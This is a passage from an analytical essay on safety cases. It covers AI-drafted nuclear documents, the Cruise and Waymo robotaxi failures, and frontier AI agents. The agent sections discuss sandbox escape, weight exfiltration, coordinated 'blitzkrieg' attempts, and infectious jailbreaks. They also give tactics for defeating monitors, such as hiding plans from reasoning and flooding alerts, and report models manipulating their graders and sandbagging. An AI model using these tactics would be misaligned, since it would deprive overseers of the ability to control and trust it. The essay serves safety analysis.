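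The strength of this reply depends on the kind of mistake. If a draft says that a valve closes when the power fails, when it actually stays open, a reviewer can look up the valve and correct the sentence. But a draft that leaves the valve out contains no false sentence to correct, and the reviewer will notice the omission only by thinking through the plant independently.

Reviewers also miss such things in documents written by people, as Boeing's and the FAA's reviewers did with the 787 battery assessment. But engineers who write an analysis by hand have to work through the plant, and may notice the missing valve as they do. If an AI writes the draft, the reviewers may be the first people to think about the plant in any detail. They may also be short of time. At ten minutes a page, 208 pages take almost 35 hours to read, and many pages of a safety analysis need far longer.

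Adelard notes that a wrong but highly plausible output is difficult to recognise, and that people can take responsibility for an AI's work only if they could do the task themselves. In its route map, it still places chat-style tools that analyse or generate safety documents in the group with minimal direct safety risk, though it warns of significant effects if nobody checks the output. The three regulators' scheme places AI that helps to design safety systems among the uses whose failure could significantly affect safety, because an unnoticed error can end up in the plant. This classification seems more suitable for the chat-style tools too, since a safety analysis that omits a failure can also let an error reach the plant.

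CNSC, ONR and NRC also warn of common cause failure where several plants use the same AI. If many applicants drafted their analyses with one tool, the same omission could appear in all of them. The regulator's review would normally be an independent check, but regulators are trying out AI too. ONR mentions trials of language models to assist with regulatory work. Given the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues found, a model reviewing another model's draft might well miss what the first left out.

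Some of the drafting is much safer to hand over to an AI. When an AI moves approved text into a regulator's format, a person can find its mistakes by comparing the two versions. Adelard points out that an AI that suggests designs can be wrong most of the time, provided that conventional methods can reliably pick out the good suggestions. An AI's list of the ways a plant can fail is harder to check, because there is no finished list to compare it with.

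AI could still help with that task as a second analyst. Adelard suggests using AI alongside a human operator to raise an alert when the two disagree, and safety engineers could do something similar. They would write their own list of failures, then have the AI produce one, and investigate whatever appears only on the AI's list. If the AI overlooked the valve, the engineers would be no worse off than if they hadn't used AI, as long as they had written their own list before seeing the AI's.

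## Driverless cars: failures found after deployment

When an AI sorts X-ray images or drafts a safety analysis, a person can check the result before anyone acts on it. A robotaxi carries out its own commands many times a second, in public traffic, with nobody at the wheel. An output limit helps little here, because almost every command that a car needs for ordinary driving is dangerous in some situation:

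| Command | When it is right | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | A child runs into the road | A lorry is close behind |
| Stay still | The car has just hit someone | The car is on a level crossing |
| Pull over to the kerb | A tyre has burst | Somebody is under the car |
| Creep forward | An ambulance needs to get past | Children are crossing in front of a school bus |

A speed cap low enough to make every command harmless would make the car too slow to be useful as a taxi. Even a cap of 8 mph would not have stopped a Cruise robotaxi from dragging a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. Whether a command is safe depends on what is around the car and whether the software has perceived it correctly. Nobody can list all those situations in advance, so companies discover some failures only once their cars are in service.

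### The San Francisco crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After the crash of 2 October 2023, it hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines. Times here are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman:

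| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman steps into a crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car and a Nissan in the next lane are accelerating towards it on a green light. |
| −4.7 | She has crossed the Cruise car's lane and stops in the Nissan's lane, because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. |
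| −0.25 | The Cruise software sends commands to brake and steer away. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, dragging her underneath. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on. |

The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it checked predicted paths only for conflicts with the car's own route, so the car did not slow down. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The car eventually braked because something was in the road ahead.

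Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if the software had reacted to the first collision. Koopman, citing a stopping calculation in the same report, writes that the car would have missed her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The car was traveling at 18.4 mph, or 27 feet a second, and she was 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at 0.9 g, a reasonable figure for a dry road, it would have needed about 12.5 feet to stop, which left the software and the brakes about a third of a second to respond.

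### Why the car pulled over

The car could have stayed where it stopped. Cruise had designed it to choose a response after every collision. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on what the car hit, where on its body the impact was, and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay still.

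Two errors combined to produce the wrong choice. The software located the impact by looking up where it had last tracked the object. The woman was so close to the bumper that the car's body hid most of her from its laser sensors, which detected only one raised leg, pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, so even with this error, it should have stayed where it was. However, the map had the edge of the lane wrong, and the software calculated that the car had further to go.

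Cruise's engineers had designed the collision system to treat everything that was not a vehicle as a person, so failing to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not change the response. But they had not allowed for the system being wrong about where she was.

Pulling over is meant to prevent a second collision and keep the road clear. The industry calls the result a "minimal risk condition", though Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, not necessarily the lowest risk. Here, a manoeuvre meant to contain one failure caused the harm in another. It relied on the same tracking that had just lost the woman, so the independence premise failed, much as it did on the 737 MAX, where faulty readings from one sensor both caused the stabiliser to move and confused the crew.

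A much cruder check limited the harm. The woman's body was holding the car back, so one front wheel spun and the wheel sensors gave conflicting readings. The software slows the car to a stop whenever the readings conflict, whatever the cause. Without this check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and said the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It also searched its driving records and ran simulations to estimate how often a similar failure could happen. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives a rate of one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. At those rates, a fleet has a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without the failure appearing, so a clean record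 up to 2 October would have been weak evidence that the design was safe.

### Standards for failures nobody has listed

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault. Carmakers have a standard for those, ISO 26262. A second standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers harm from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, which is what Burton's causal chain for a pedestrian detector describes. It divides driving scenarios into four groups:

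| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The developer has shown that the car copes | The developer knows that the car may do harm |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of the scenario, but the car would cope | Nobody has thought of the scenario, and the car would do harm |

The developer improves the car, or restricts where it drives, until the risk from the known unsafe scenarios is acceptable. The developer also has to search for unknown ones, using varied road tests and simulation, and then argue that those still undiscovered are rare enough. The standard expects the developer to keep searching after the cars go into service.

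Simulation can find many failures. *TeraSim* (2025) ran an open-source driving program, Autoware Universe, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. The program crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. But the simulator gave the program the exact position of every other road user, so it tested only the program's planning. Such a simulation would not have exposed the Cruise failure, which began when the car lost track of a person.

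There is also a statistical way to estimate how much remains undiscovered, known as the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose that a company sorts the unusual events from its fleet into kinds:

chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of events

If 2,000 unusual events include 40 kinds that have happened only once, about one in 50 future unusual events will be of a new kind. This estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides events into kinds, and it does not measure how bad the new ones will be.

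Whether a scenario counts as unknown partly depends on where the analyst starts. According to Koopman, Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking a pedestrian in these circumstances. The chain of events was certainly odd, but an analyst who started from the harm could have drawn a fault tree for "car drives off with a person underneath" without thinking of the Nissan. In working out what would stop the car from moving, the analyst would have found that it depended on a guess about where the impact had been.

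UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and written mainly by Koopman, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for driving. The developer has to claim that the car is acceptably safe, support the claim with argument and evidence, and have an independent assessor review the result. The safety case must address the hazards and pitfalls on the standard's long lists or give a reason for leaving any out. Analysts can use these lists to check for problems others have found, but the lists can't be complete either.

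Its most useful requirement for unlisted failures is the safety performance indicator, a measurement of whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, Cruise might have claimed that after hitting a person, its cars stay still until someone has checked. The indicator would be the number of times a car moved within a minute of touching anything that was not a vehicle, and the threshold would be zero. A car that bumped a traffic cone and then pulled over would have exceeded the threshold without hurting anyone, and engineers would then have had to explain why the claim was false.

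ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the two ISO standards to components that use AI. Under it, developers should turn the safety requirements for the whole car into requirements for the AI component, and should specify the training and test data, check them and search them for gaps. A developer who knows that the data contain few people lying on the ground could then record this as a possible cause of failure before anyone is hurt. Developers should also provide an assurance argument for the component and arrange monitoring once the car is in use. The document doesn't specify how much data is enough, and probably no standard could.

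### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, set out its method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The top-level claim in its safety case is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo sorts hazards into three layers: the car's architecture (a sensor fails), its driving behaviour (the software misjudges a gap) and the daily running of the service (a passenger gets out into traffic). Before each software release, Waymo checks the software against a set of criteria and predicts how it will perform. After release, it compares the prediction with what happens on the road, so field data are part of the argument from the start.

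Waymo and others have published several comparisons with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of a study of insurance claims:

| Miles without a driver | Measure | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crash rates | 80% lower for crashes with a reported injury, 55% lower for crashes reported to the police |
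| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, against all drivers | 88% fewer for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, against drivers of newer cars | 86% fewer for property damage, 90% fewer for injury |
| 56.7 million | Crash rates for eleven types of crash | Largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections; crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly |

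The comparison at 56.7 million miles appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, and its results are consistent with Waymo's.

These differences are large enough that errors in the comparison are unlikely to explain all of them. Human benchmarks are still hard to match to robotaxi data, partly because human drivers do not report every minor crash and robotaxi companies have to. Researchers correct for this and for differences in road and vehicle type. Waymo employees wrote the main crash studies, though the insurance claims come from a separate source.

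The evidence is weaker for the most severe crashes. The United States has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so fewer than one would be expected in 56.7 million miles. Waymo reached 200 million miles in February 2026, and at the same rate, human drivers would be expected to have two or three deaths over that distance. Waymo's cars received many software updates along the way, so only part of the record comes from the current software.

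A good average can also hide a specific weakness. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver, according to its model, would have hit her at about 14 mph. That may be right, but the comparison covers only how quickly each would brake, and a careful parent might have been driving at 10 mph before the child appeared. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

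### Stopped school buses

In every American state, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving past such buses after first stopping for them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software included a feature to keep the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had been there for some time without causing this behaviour, but an update in August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way.

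Both parts had a sensible purpose, but their combination caused the dangerous behaviour. The constancy premise failed as it did on the 737 MAX, where an unchanged sensor became dangerous because a new function relied on it. The failure also resembles Cruise's, since in both cases a car that should have stayed still moved because of a rule about keeping out of the way.

Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had new software by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem, however many miles they covered.

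Austin's school buses carry cameras that record drivers who pass them, and the local school district collected violations independently of Waymo. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency thought there had likely been earlier cases, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

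The violations continued after the update, and Blad reports that the Austin district had counted 23 by late January 2026. One of them, on 12 January, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) says in its preliminary findings that the car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

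The update had removed one cause, but another could still lead to the same harm. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

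Both statements can be true. The faulty software was widely in use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 40 weeks of school have followed. If there had been 30 incidents in the first period and 50 in the second (invented numbers), most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 3.3 to about 1.3. The real numbers would show whether the rate fell, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency's filing marks the total as confidential. It adds that an inquiry of this kind is not a finding that the fix failed.

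The districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo for a simpler measure, which was to stop offering rides while children were travelling to and from school. This would have worked whatever the cause of the violations, including a mistaken assistant. Waymo has accepted similar restrictions for other failures it discovered in service. When it found that its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA describes another recall in which cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a fix. Doing the same around schools would have cost it some fares at busy times, which seems reasonable while the violations continued.

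### How far field data can go

Supporters of field data can point to the speed of the first school bus fix. Nobody had listed "the car mistakes waiting for obstruction" as a failure mode, but Waymo noticed it when the fleet encountered it, and every car had the update eight weeks after the first known case. Common failures show up early in a fleet's driving, whether or not an analyst has thought of them. Society also judges human drivers mainly by their records, without a complete list of the ways they fail.

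The objection is that the failure has to happen first. It may then happen again before the company can correct it:

further events before the fix = miles driven per week × weeks until the fix ÷ average miles between events

For a fix that takes eight weeks:

| Average miles between events | Fleet driving 2 million miles a week | Fleet driving 20 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 160 | 1,600 |
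| 10 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 100 million | 0.16 | 1.6 |

The last two rows show the range Cruise estimated for its own failure. A rare failure appears sooner in a larger fleet, but it also recurs more often unless the company responds faster or stops the cars. Cruise kept its driverless fleet running for more than three weeks after the crash.

How bad the first event is matters as much as how rare it is. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually harms nobody, so the company gets a warning, much as a leak warns operators of a cracked pipe. Nobody noticed such a warning before the Cruise failure. Companies can look for earlier signs by counting near misses. In *Automated Driving System* (2025), which closed the investigation after Cruise had shut down, NHTSA counted 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians in Cruise's records and five collisions, three of them with injuries. The conflicts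 provide over 200 times as many events to learn from, but they show how well the cars avoid people, and only a collision tests what a car does after hitting someone.

Field evidence also has to reach the people who judge it. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise played or tried to play the full video to regulators that day but did not point out the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. It found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead them. But Koopman notes that Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. A safety case that relies on monitoring needs some evidence that the company does not control, such as footage from the cameras on Austin's buses.

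Field data can replace a list of failures when those failures are fairly frequent, easy to notice and mild the first few times. Field data come too late for a rare failure that may kill or maim somebody the first time it happens, so the designer needs a form of containment that works even when the cause is unknown. For collisions, Koopman suggests that the car should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but by then the car was already pulling over. Waiting would have blocked a lane for perhaps a minute. The rule would need exceptions for places such as level crossings, and remote staff make mistakes too, as the wrong answer in Austin shows. Even so, the car would at least have been stationary while Cruise's staff looked for the woman.

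## AI agents: when the possible actions have no fixed limit

A robotaxi can do little more than steer, brake and accelerate, and the hard part is knowing which of these is safe at a given moment. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works towards a goal by taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next one. Agents can write and run code, operate other software and send requests over networks. Their possible actions cannot all be listed in advance, because an agent with permission to run code can do things that nobody has thought of.

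Even modest permissions can allow more than they appear to. In a constructed example, a company lets an agent only read sales records and save reports in a shared folder. Years ago, somebody set up another computer to run any program it finds in that folder each night, so the agent can cause a program to run on that computer by saving a file. To find the true output limit, the analyst would have to trace everything that uses the agent's files, and check again whenever the company installs new software.

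### Failures that work against the barrier

The wall of a glovebox has to withstand the robot arm's force, but the arm doesn't search for the thinnest part of the wall. An AI agent can search for a way out of its sandbox, the restricted computing environment that should keep it away from everything outside. Suppose there are 10,000 conceivable routes out and the builders have closed all but one. If a fault sends the agent down one random route a year, it will take the open one about once in 10,000 years. If the agent instead tries a new route every second, it will get out in less than three hours.

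An agent might reach outside its sandbox without being malicious, because something there could help it finish its task. Official statements on incidents that developers disclosed in July and August 2026, including Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), show that the developers had wrongly assumed some test environments were isolated.

Tests and monitors are barriers too. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic disclosed in a registration statement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026 that AI models, including its own, had tried to interfere with or manipulate the mechanisms that evaluate, grade or oversee them. The company also said that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

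This undermines two of the five premises. Independence fails if the agent can weaken the safeguards meant to stop it. Coverage becomes harder to establish because test results may not represent ordinary use. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, 30,000 clean tests are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Six steps for analysing an AI system

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, modelled a framework for advanced AI on failure modes and effects analysis. It has six steps:

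1. Define the whole system, including the models, other software and the people who supervise them, and say where the developer wants to use it.
2. Name the outcomes that must not happen.
3. Justify the assumptions that do not depend on the AI's behaviour, such as how well the company protects its servers from burglars and hackers.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, for example one agent and the model that monitors it.
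5. Argue that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Argue the same for subsystems acting together.

The framework starts from the harm, as a fault tree does. This makes sense when nobody can list what the parts might do, because an ordinary FMEA starts from such a list.

One unacceptable outcome Clymer and colleagues consider is that a model's weights leave the developer's servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

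A hypothetical company wants to run 1,000 copies of a coding agent for six months, each with its own monitor. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Outsiders could steal the model's weights without the AI's help, or an agent could send the weights out or help a thief. Auditors can examine the risk from outsiders acting alone by trying to break in. Examining the risk that an agent is involved requires the remaining steps.

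A simple model gives each of n subsystems an independent chance p of causing the outcome:

chance that at least one does = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 100,000, the chance for 1,000 agents is about 1%. Clymer and colleagues reject this model, partly because a company that caught one agent trying would not leave the others running. If it shuts them all down after the first attempt it catches, the weights leave only if an attempt succeeds before that:

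chance of success before capture = P(succeeds) ÷ (P(succeeds) + P(caught))

To estimate these two probabilities, testers build a mock version of the company's systems and have the agent try its best to get the weights out. Say that 1% of attempts succeed, the monitor catches 49%, and the other 50% fail unnoticed. The agent then has a 2% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If there is a 5% chance that any agent makes a serious attempt within the six months, the overall risk is 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable threshold.

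However, an agent that fails unnoticed may learn about the defences. If later attempts succeed 10% of the time and the monitor catches only 40%, the agent's chance of succeeding before it is caught rises from 2% to 11%, and the overall risk is more than five times the threshold. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting the agent practise several times before measuring its success rate.

The last step is to consider agents acting together. If 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of success, make their first attempt at the same moment, the company has no time to react, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Clymer and colleagues call this strategy a blitzkrieg and suggest monitoring the messages between agents, since agents would normally have to agree on a time. But copies of the same model might respond to the same cue without exchanging messages.

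Another possible cause is an infectious jailbreak, a text that makes a model ignore its rules and pass it on to other models. Developers could restrict communication and quarantine the affected agents, but this would be too late if the agents behaved normally until most of them had received the text. The sixth step is also the hardest to test, because testers would have to train a very large group of agents to cooperate against a mock company.

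### Probabilities and unsafe commands

Clymer and colleagues also let developers assign a probability to each claim and combine them into an overall risk, as in a probabilistic risk assessment. For a sandbox and a monitor, the rule is

P(both fail) = P(sandbox fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the sandbox has failed)

If the sandbox and the monitor each fail 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But an agent that has left the sandbox may be able to reach the monitor's records. If this raises the monitor's chance of failure to 50%, both fail once in 200 attempts. The result depends on how likely the monitor is to fail once the sandbox has failed, which is the number the analyst is least able to measure.

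Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, therefore prefer a risk threshold stated in words. They think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical thresholds for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). They suggest that developers could check that a safety case covers all the main types of risk by using FMEA or STPA, the hazard analysis that the American nuclear industry proposed for digital protection systems.

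Checking every action of an agent against STPA's four kinds of unsafe command would be hopeless, but an analyst can check the commands of the safeguard. For example, for the command "pause the agent":

| Unsafe command | How the agent could contribute |
|---|---|
| The monitor does not pause the agent when it should | The agent leaves its plan out of the written reasoning that the monitor reads |
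| The monitor pauses the agent when it is doing nothing wrong | The agent's odd but harmless actions cause so many false alarms that staff make the monitor less sensitive |
| The pause comes too late | The agent finishes the harmful action before anyone reads the alert |
| The pause ends too soon | Staff rely on the agent's own account of what happened |

The table has only four rows no matter how many actions the agent can take, but each row can have many causes. An analyst who leaves out the right-hand column would treat the monitor's failures as unrelated to the agent.

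### Arguing that the AI is too weak to do harm

In 2024, researchers mostly considered a simpler approach, which was to argue that an AI system could not cause a given harm even if it tried, because it lacked the capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) used this kind of argument, called an inability argument, to sketch a safety case for the models of that time. Similarly, the uninsulated vessel needed no switch because full power could not overheat the fluid.

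Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (later the AI Security Institute), wrote a detailed template for cyberattacks. The developer has to:

1. Describe a type of attack by its attacker, method and target. In their example, someone without technical expertise uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
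2. Choose test tasks that the AI could do if it were capable of helping with that attack. These might be capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.
3. Measure how well people at different skill levels do without the AI, and set a threshold.
4. Test the AI, after making a serious effort to bring out its best performance.

Suppose that non-experts solve 10% of the tasks alone and 15% with the AI, while junior security workers solve 40% alone. The developer can then argue that the AI does not raise non-experts to the level of junior security workers.

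Goemans and colleagues ask the developer to test at least the easiest types of attack. If the AI can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones, so the developer does not need a complete list of attacks. This bounding case works only if attacks that are harder for people are also harder for the AI. But an AI might fail at a step that any junior worker could manage and still be excellent at searching a million lines of code for a flaw.

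The template deals with unforeseen attacks by dividing all attacks into conventional and novel ones. These two categories cover every attack by definition, but for novel attacks the developer has to rely on monitoring after release and a plan for withdrawing the model. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to shut down a product. A developer that has published the weights cannot withdraw the model. The robotaxi companies had a similar problem with failures they discovered in service, although they could recall their cars.

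Test scores can also understate what a model can do. The testers may not have found the best instructions or tools for the model, and users may find better ones later. Or the model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

### What the models of 2026 can do

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out in advance when an inability argument is no longer enough. A model needs sufficient safeguards before release if it has "High" capability in a field such as cybersecurity, meaning it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. If its capability is "Critical", meaning it could create unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, it also needs safeguards during development.

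In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that the company did so because the model could identify and exploit serious software flaws. In August, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its then-unreleased model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

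A developer with such results can no longer claim that its model is too weak for a serious cyberattack. Better testing won't restore that argument, because the model has already shown the capability in tests. The developer has to add safeguards or show that the model will not misuse that capability.

*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network restrictions, isolated untrusted code more strongly and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involves tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false and should pause the activity if they cannot.

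A response within an hour may be fast enough to stop an agent that is slowly corrupting a set of files. But if one of 10,000 routes out of the sandbox is open, an agent that tries one route every second would try 3,600 in that hour and have a 36% chance of finding the open one. Slow monitoring therefore needs a barrier that can hold for at least as long as the response takes.

The assumption that models don't sandbag (deliberately score low on tests) has also weakened. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that more capable models have become better at getting around oversight, including by concealing misaligned objectives (ones that conflict with their developer's intentions). A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is weaker evidence that a model lacks them if the model might have a hidden reason to score low.

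Some narrower inability claims remain in use. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 includes the claim that the model could not undermine the assessment of its own alignment, partly because it was not very reliable on complex tasks. This kind of claim weakens each time the developer makes its models more reliable, and reliability is one of the main things customers pay for.

### Anthropic's pathways to harm

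The report on Opus 4.6 identified eight pathways by which a model might cause a catastrophe through sabotage. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* lists them. Six of them start with the model's work inside Anthropic:

- doing safety research slightly badly across many tasks ("diffuse sandbagging");
- sabotaging particular pieces of critical code;
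- inserting hidden backdoors to help future misaligned models;
- poisoning training data;
- copying itself to outside servers;
- keeping unauthorised copies of itself running within the company.

The other two are sabotage at competing AI developers and manipulation of government decisions.

Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". According to SOFX, much of Anthropic's confidence came from the continuity between Opus 4.6 and earlier models, which many people had used without signs of such behaviour. Lee and colleagues note that developers often judge an AI system against an existing one that nobody formally certified. If each model only has to be about as safe as the last, small increases in risk can add up over several generations of models.

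Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers more capable models, including one called Mythos 5. It also has eight pathways. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the LessWrong forum, Anthropic starts from the harm to expect with no mitigation. It then separates the listed pathways from any others, and misalignment that arises naturally from misalignment that people or AI models engineer deliberately. This is close to a probabilistic risk assessment, although the main conclusions are in words:

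| Type of misalignment | Anthropic's analysis without mitigation | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Deliberately engineered | Risk is low | No separate claim |

The middle column is mostly about whether the failure exists or how much harm to expect from it. The right-hand column is closer to a postulated-failure analysis, because it assumes the misalignment and covers what would stop it. Anthropic is least confident there about the worst case, a model that is secretly misaligned everywhere. It therefore has to rely on such a model being very unlikely, whereas the aquarium owner could ignore how reliable her thermostat was.

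Suppose that "somewhat likely" means 60%, and that a pervasively misaligned model would cause a catastrophe unless a safeguard stopped it. To keep the risk below the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as an example, the chance that the model is pervasively misaligned would have to be below one in 400. Anthropic supports its judgement with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. This evidence is relevant, but it would be hard to turn into a figure as precise as one in 400.

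Anthropic relies on analysis alone to dismiss pathways that are not on the list, claiming that its threat modelling is sufficient. For the two pathways outside the company, it relies on both analysis and mitigations. It considers catastrophic harm from external use less likely than from internal use, and somewhat likely to be mitigated.

The pathways inside the company depend more on safeguards such as code reviews, sandboxes, software that blocks certain actions and automated monitoring. Much of that monitoring happens after the action. It can still help when the harm is reversible, because engineers who discover a sabotaged program the next day can usually restore the old version. It can't bring back weights that have left the servers, which is presumably why Anthropic assesses irreversible harm separately. Diffuse sandbagging is also difficult to monitor because no single piece of slightly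 poor research looks like an attack, so there may be no event to detect.

The report acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning, but it is a poor independent check because models share many mistakes and the assessment is about whether Claude models are trustworthy.

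METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, also reviewed the misalignment section. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review is therefore useful for checking the argument but provides only weak evidence that the facts behind it are correct.

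### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The 2024 cyber template was for decisions about releasing a model. By contrast, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) emphasises that in other industries a safety case begins with development and continues until decommissioning. This matters for agents because they can run code and use tools during training.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

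The guidelines combine evidence about the model with safeguards around it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives these examples:

- *Alignment.* Developers repair training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested. If recognition passes a set threshold, this blocks further progress.
- *Containment.* Developers use versions of the model from the current training run to attack the sandbox and find gaps in it. They also store records of the agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter.
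- *Monitoring.* A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts the person on call and can pause the run automatically.

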